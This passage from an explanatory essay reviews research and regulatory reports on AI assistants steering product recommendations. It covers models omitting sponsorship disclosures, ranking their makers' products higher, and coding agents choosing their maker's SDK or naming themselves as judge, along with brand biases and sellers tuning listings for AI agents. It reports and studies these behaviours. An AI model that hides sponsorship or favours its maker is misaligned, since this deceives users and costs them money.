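Fact-checking would not have revealed the steering either. In a second experiment, the traveller asked for a flight with an unsponsored airline, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when a model mentioned the sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the statements and may have missed some errors.

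### Models that recommend their own maker

Assistants can also favour a company without being told to. Dubash and Friedler (*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark scores. On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. A model that moved its maker's product up one place in every fifth ranking would produce the same average.

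This is an interest test in which the obvious beneficiary is the sponsor or maker, and benchmark scores stand in for the honest ranking. As with Amazon's search rankings, hidden quality is a problem, because benchmark scores can miss a product's advantages in price, speed or reliability.

Comparing the three makers' models offers a way around this problem. If OpenAI's products have merits that benchmarks miss, Claude and Gemini should rank them higher too. Subtracting the rank that rivals' models give a product from the rank its maker's model gives it would remove the effect of those merits. The remaining difference could still come from training data, because a company's model may have been trained on more text about its maker's products than its rivals' models were, and would then favour those products even if nobody had planned it.

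*The Quiet Bundling* found a much larger preference in coding agents and traced part of it to a source. The study covered about 3,600 decisions by Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. In one experiment, each agent was given 25 programming tasks that required adding an AI feature and choosing a software development kit (SDK), the code library a program uses to call a company's models. Claude chose Anthropic's SDK more than 80% of the time, and Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's.

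The researchers then told each agent that the rival's kit was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not. Claude's preference disappeared when the researchers ran the same model directly, without the Claude Code software.

| Decision | Claude in Claude Code | Same model, run directly |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Anthropic's kit with no other guidance | More than 80% | 22% |
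| Chose Anthropic's kit when told OpenAI's was better | 88% | 16% |
| Named Claude as judge when told a competitor was better | 92% | 7% |

This comparison changes the software and keeps the model the same, so it is strong evidence that the software caused the preference. Each task was repeated five times, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of decisions, but differences this large don't depend on a big sample.

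Claude Code includes a set of instructions for working with Anthropic's software kit. The description of when to use them includes no instruction to prefer Anthropic, but Claude cited it as a reason to do so in one recorded chain of reasoning. Anthropic may have just wanted Claude to write correct code for the kit. An agent with good instructions for one kit might also serve the user better by choosing it. That is a reasonable defence of the choice of kit, but it doesn't explain why Claude named itself as judge in tasks such as certifying elections or arbitrating contracts.

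The results for Claude run directly also weaken the evidence that Codex favours its maker. Without its usual software, Claude, Anthropic's model, chose OpenAI's kit on most runs, perhaps because public code uses that kit more often. Codex's rate of nearly 100% is almost 50 percentage points above an even split between the two kits, but closer to 20 points above Claude's rate.

The same study found no meaningful sign that the agents gave higher marks to code they believed their own company's model had written. Self-preference in one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence of self-preference in another, and an audit has to test each kind separately.

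### Familiar brands and American ones

Some default preferences benefit companies with no connection to the model's maker. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three commercial models on skincare recommendations. When every product had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands 100% of the time. This advantage disappeared when a competitor had a higher rating, even by less than 0.1 stars.

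An audit of ordinary products would miss the preference, even with thousands of questions, because the products' ratings usually differ by enough to outweigh it. The preference determined every recommendation among equally rated products, so testing a handful of such products could reveal it.

Close choices are also more informative if the preference works gradually. In a logistic model like the one for flights, a tilt adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and the rise from 22.4% to 23.4% corresponds to about 0.057. The same tilt would raise an honest rate of 50% to 51.4%, which takes about 20,000 choices in each arm to detect. Detecting it takes about half a million choices in each arm if the honest rate is 1%.

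When two face creams have identical specifications, a familiar brand may be the only remaining clue to their quality, so an assistant's preference for known brands isn't necessarily a fault. A careful human shopper might choose the same way. But if many assistants break ties like this, they could all favour the same few companies.

Some assistants also favour brands from their maker's country. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, including hotel chains, electric cars and running shoes. They wrote the questions for different types of customer, such as bargain hunters and environmentally conscious buyers, and recorded the top five recommendations in each answer. Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and places. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, was more balanced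 but still had detectable geographic preferences.

The pattern held across types of customer, so a few odd questions don't explain it. It could still have come from training data, since English-language text discusses American companies more. Some of the recommendations may also suit the people asking. In one example, GPT answered a question about punctual airlines with three American carriers and two Japanese ones, which might suit someone in California but not someone in Poland.

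Of the audits, this is the weakest test of whether recommendations serve the interests of a sponsor or developer. Google and OpenAI don't obviously gain when someone stays in an American hotel, so there is no clear benefit to compare with the recommendations. DeepSeek's answers to the same questions provide a baseline, but they can't show which model is closer to an honest recommendation. With only three developers, two American and one Chinese, the effect of a developer's country is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that differs between them.

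The baseline also depends on which brands the auditor counts. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) advises auditors to list the competing brands before they look at any answers. If they build the list from the assistant's recommendations, the audit omits any brand the assistant never mentions, even though the steering may have harmed that brand most. The paper also treats a recommendation as a probability, which auditors estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often each brand appears near the top.

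### Listings written for machines

A neutral assistant can still give tilted recommendations if sellers shape what it reads. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* provides large-scale evidence of this from more than six million Etsy listings. It measures, in bits, how much a listing's text helps a language model predict whether an AI agent would select the product. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this information increased by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase.

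The timing is consistent with an effect of AI. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, describes a rise after ChatGPT's launch, then a dip, then another rise when ChatGPT gained live web search in 2024. Listings for art and collectibles, whose buyers may dislike AI involvement, showed almost no change.

The researchers also tested some innocent explanations. Text whose wording is regulated did not change in the same way, so the result is probably not an artefact of the measurement. Having a language model rewrite listings generically produced a far smaller effect, which makes it less likely that the change came merely from sellers using chatbots to write their descriptions. The listings became no more informative to people, so clearer writing isn't a good explanation either.

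Sellers may have deliberately optimised for AI agents, but there are other possible explanations. Chicago Booth also mentions that sellers may have copied successful competitors or used a language model to guess what human buyers would like. Changes in Etsy's own advice to sellers could have had a similar effect, which we couldn't detect from the regulated text.

The measure also doesn't show whether a change to a listing helps or hurts the seller, because more information makes an agent's decision more predictable whether it selects the product or rejects it. For example, the word "junk" made agents more predictable, but few sellers would add it to attract customers. The study is therefore good evidence that listings changed in a way that affects AI agents' decisions, but it doesn't show how much any seller's sales changed.

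An experiment can measure the direction by changing a phrase while keeping the product the same. Chu and Hou added authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, which helped a skincare product about as much as an extra 0.17 stars. When every brand used the tactic, their average payoff on the study's scale fell from 0.802 to 0.007, and brands that didn't use it got no recommendations. An auditor who compared only the participating brands would find that nobody had gained, so the comparison has to include listings from before the language spread or brands that didn't use it.

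### Platforms and sellers that learn separately

Ranking can make this kind of influence more harmful. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a platform, six sellers and an AI shopping agent. The agent gives each product a score:

score = α × quality − β × price + bias

The bias term adds points for a high position on the page, a badge such as "Best Seller", a persuasive description, or a decoy that makes the product look better by comparison. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments. Sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to optimise their descriptions. The platform and sellers all use Q-learning and never communicate.

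The main outcome is the quality of the product the agent buys minus its price.

| Who learned | Average outcome for consumers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; honest ranking and descriptions | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers did slightly better when only the sellers learned, because the best sellers had the highest margins and could afford the most optimisation. The extra persuasion therefore helped good products. When the platform also learned, it sold the top positions, and low-quality sellers could buy them. If the combined effect had been the sum of the separate effects, consumers would have lost 17.4%, less than half of the actual loss.

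The simulation used no language model. Its agent is a formula whose biases Affonso set using earlier tests of real models. The agent never improves, and consumers never abandon it for a better one. The harm also depended heavily on one extreme setting. With the platform's ranking held fixed, sellers' optimisation helped consumers even when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when quality counted for nothing. I would treat the model as a demonstration that two separate pushes can reinforce each other, and put little weight on the 37.1% figure.

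Position alone accounted for most of the harm. An auditor can measure how a real agent responds to position, without any data from the platform, by showing it the same products many times in random order. An unbiased agent should choose from the top half of the page 50% of the time. Affonso cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 did so 77% of the time, a difference an auditor could detect with about 30 independent choices.

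This measures a weakness in the agent, which anyone who controls the order of the products can exploit. To find out whether a platform exploits it, the auditor would also need to know how the platform ranks products. That would raise the same disputes as in search-engine audits about quality that the auditor can't observe.

### What regulators have set out

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, covered many of these risks in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. In its announcement, *AI agents*, the authority warns of self-preferencing and of advertising or partnerships that could influence answers. It calls for vigilance over the parameters that affect how agents select, rank and recommend services, and for more technical analysis by PEReN, the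 French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms. The opinion is advisory, and in it the authority does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

In an experiment described by PPC Land, the authority also put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs in May 2026 and recorded which websites each consulted and cited. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about finding products but cited it in 1.0% of the answers. Gemini's most visited site for such questions was YouTube, which Google owns, at 19.4%.

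The authority says the tests are not statistically significant, and they measured sources, not the quality of the recommendations. Gemini may visit YouTube because the site has many product reviews. The Reddit result is more useful to an auditor because if an assistant reads a site but rarely cites it, someone could plant recommendations there and leave almost no trace in the citations. To find them, an auditor would need the operator's record of everything the assistant had read.

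On 30 October 2026, Britain's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, through their shared forum, the DRCF. It sets out their existing work on personal AI agents, how they will cooperate as use grows, and how current law applies. In November they sent ministers the *DRCF Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which includes their expectations of companies that sell such agents.

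The Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and that personalisation could make steering harder for consumers to see. It says steering is likely to be unlawful if it harms consumers' economic interests, and that recent enforcement has depended on the effect on consumers' decisions, whether people or algorithms caused it.

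A randomised experiment measures that effect and, unlike the Libor prosecutions, doesn't depend on what anyone believed. Economic harm is harder to establish. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their chosen book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive assistant kept their books about as often as everyone else. After learning which titles were sponsored, about 5% of the participants in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money. The harm is much clearer in the flight experiment, where the customer pays almost twice as much for an equivalent ticket.
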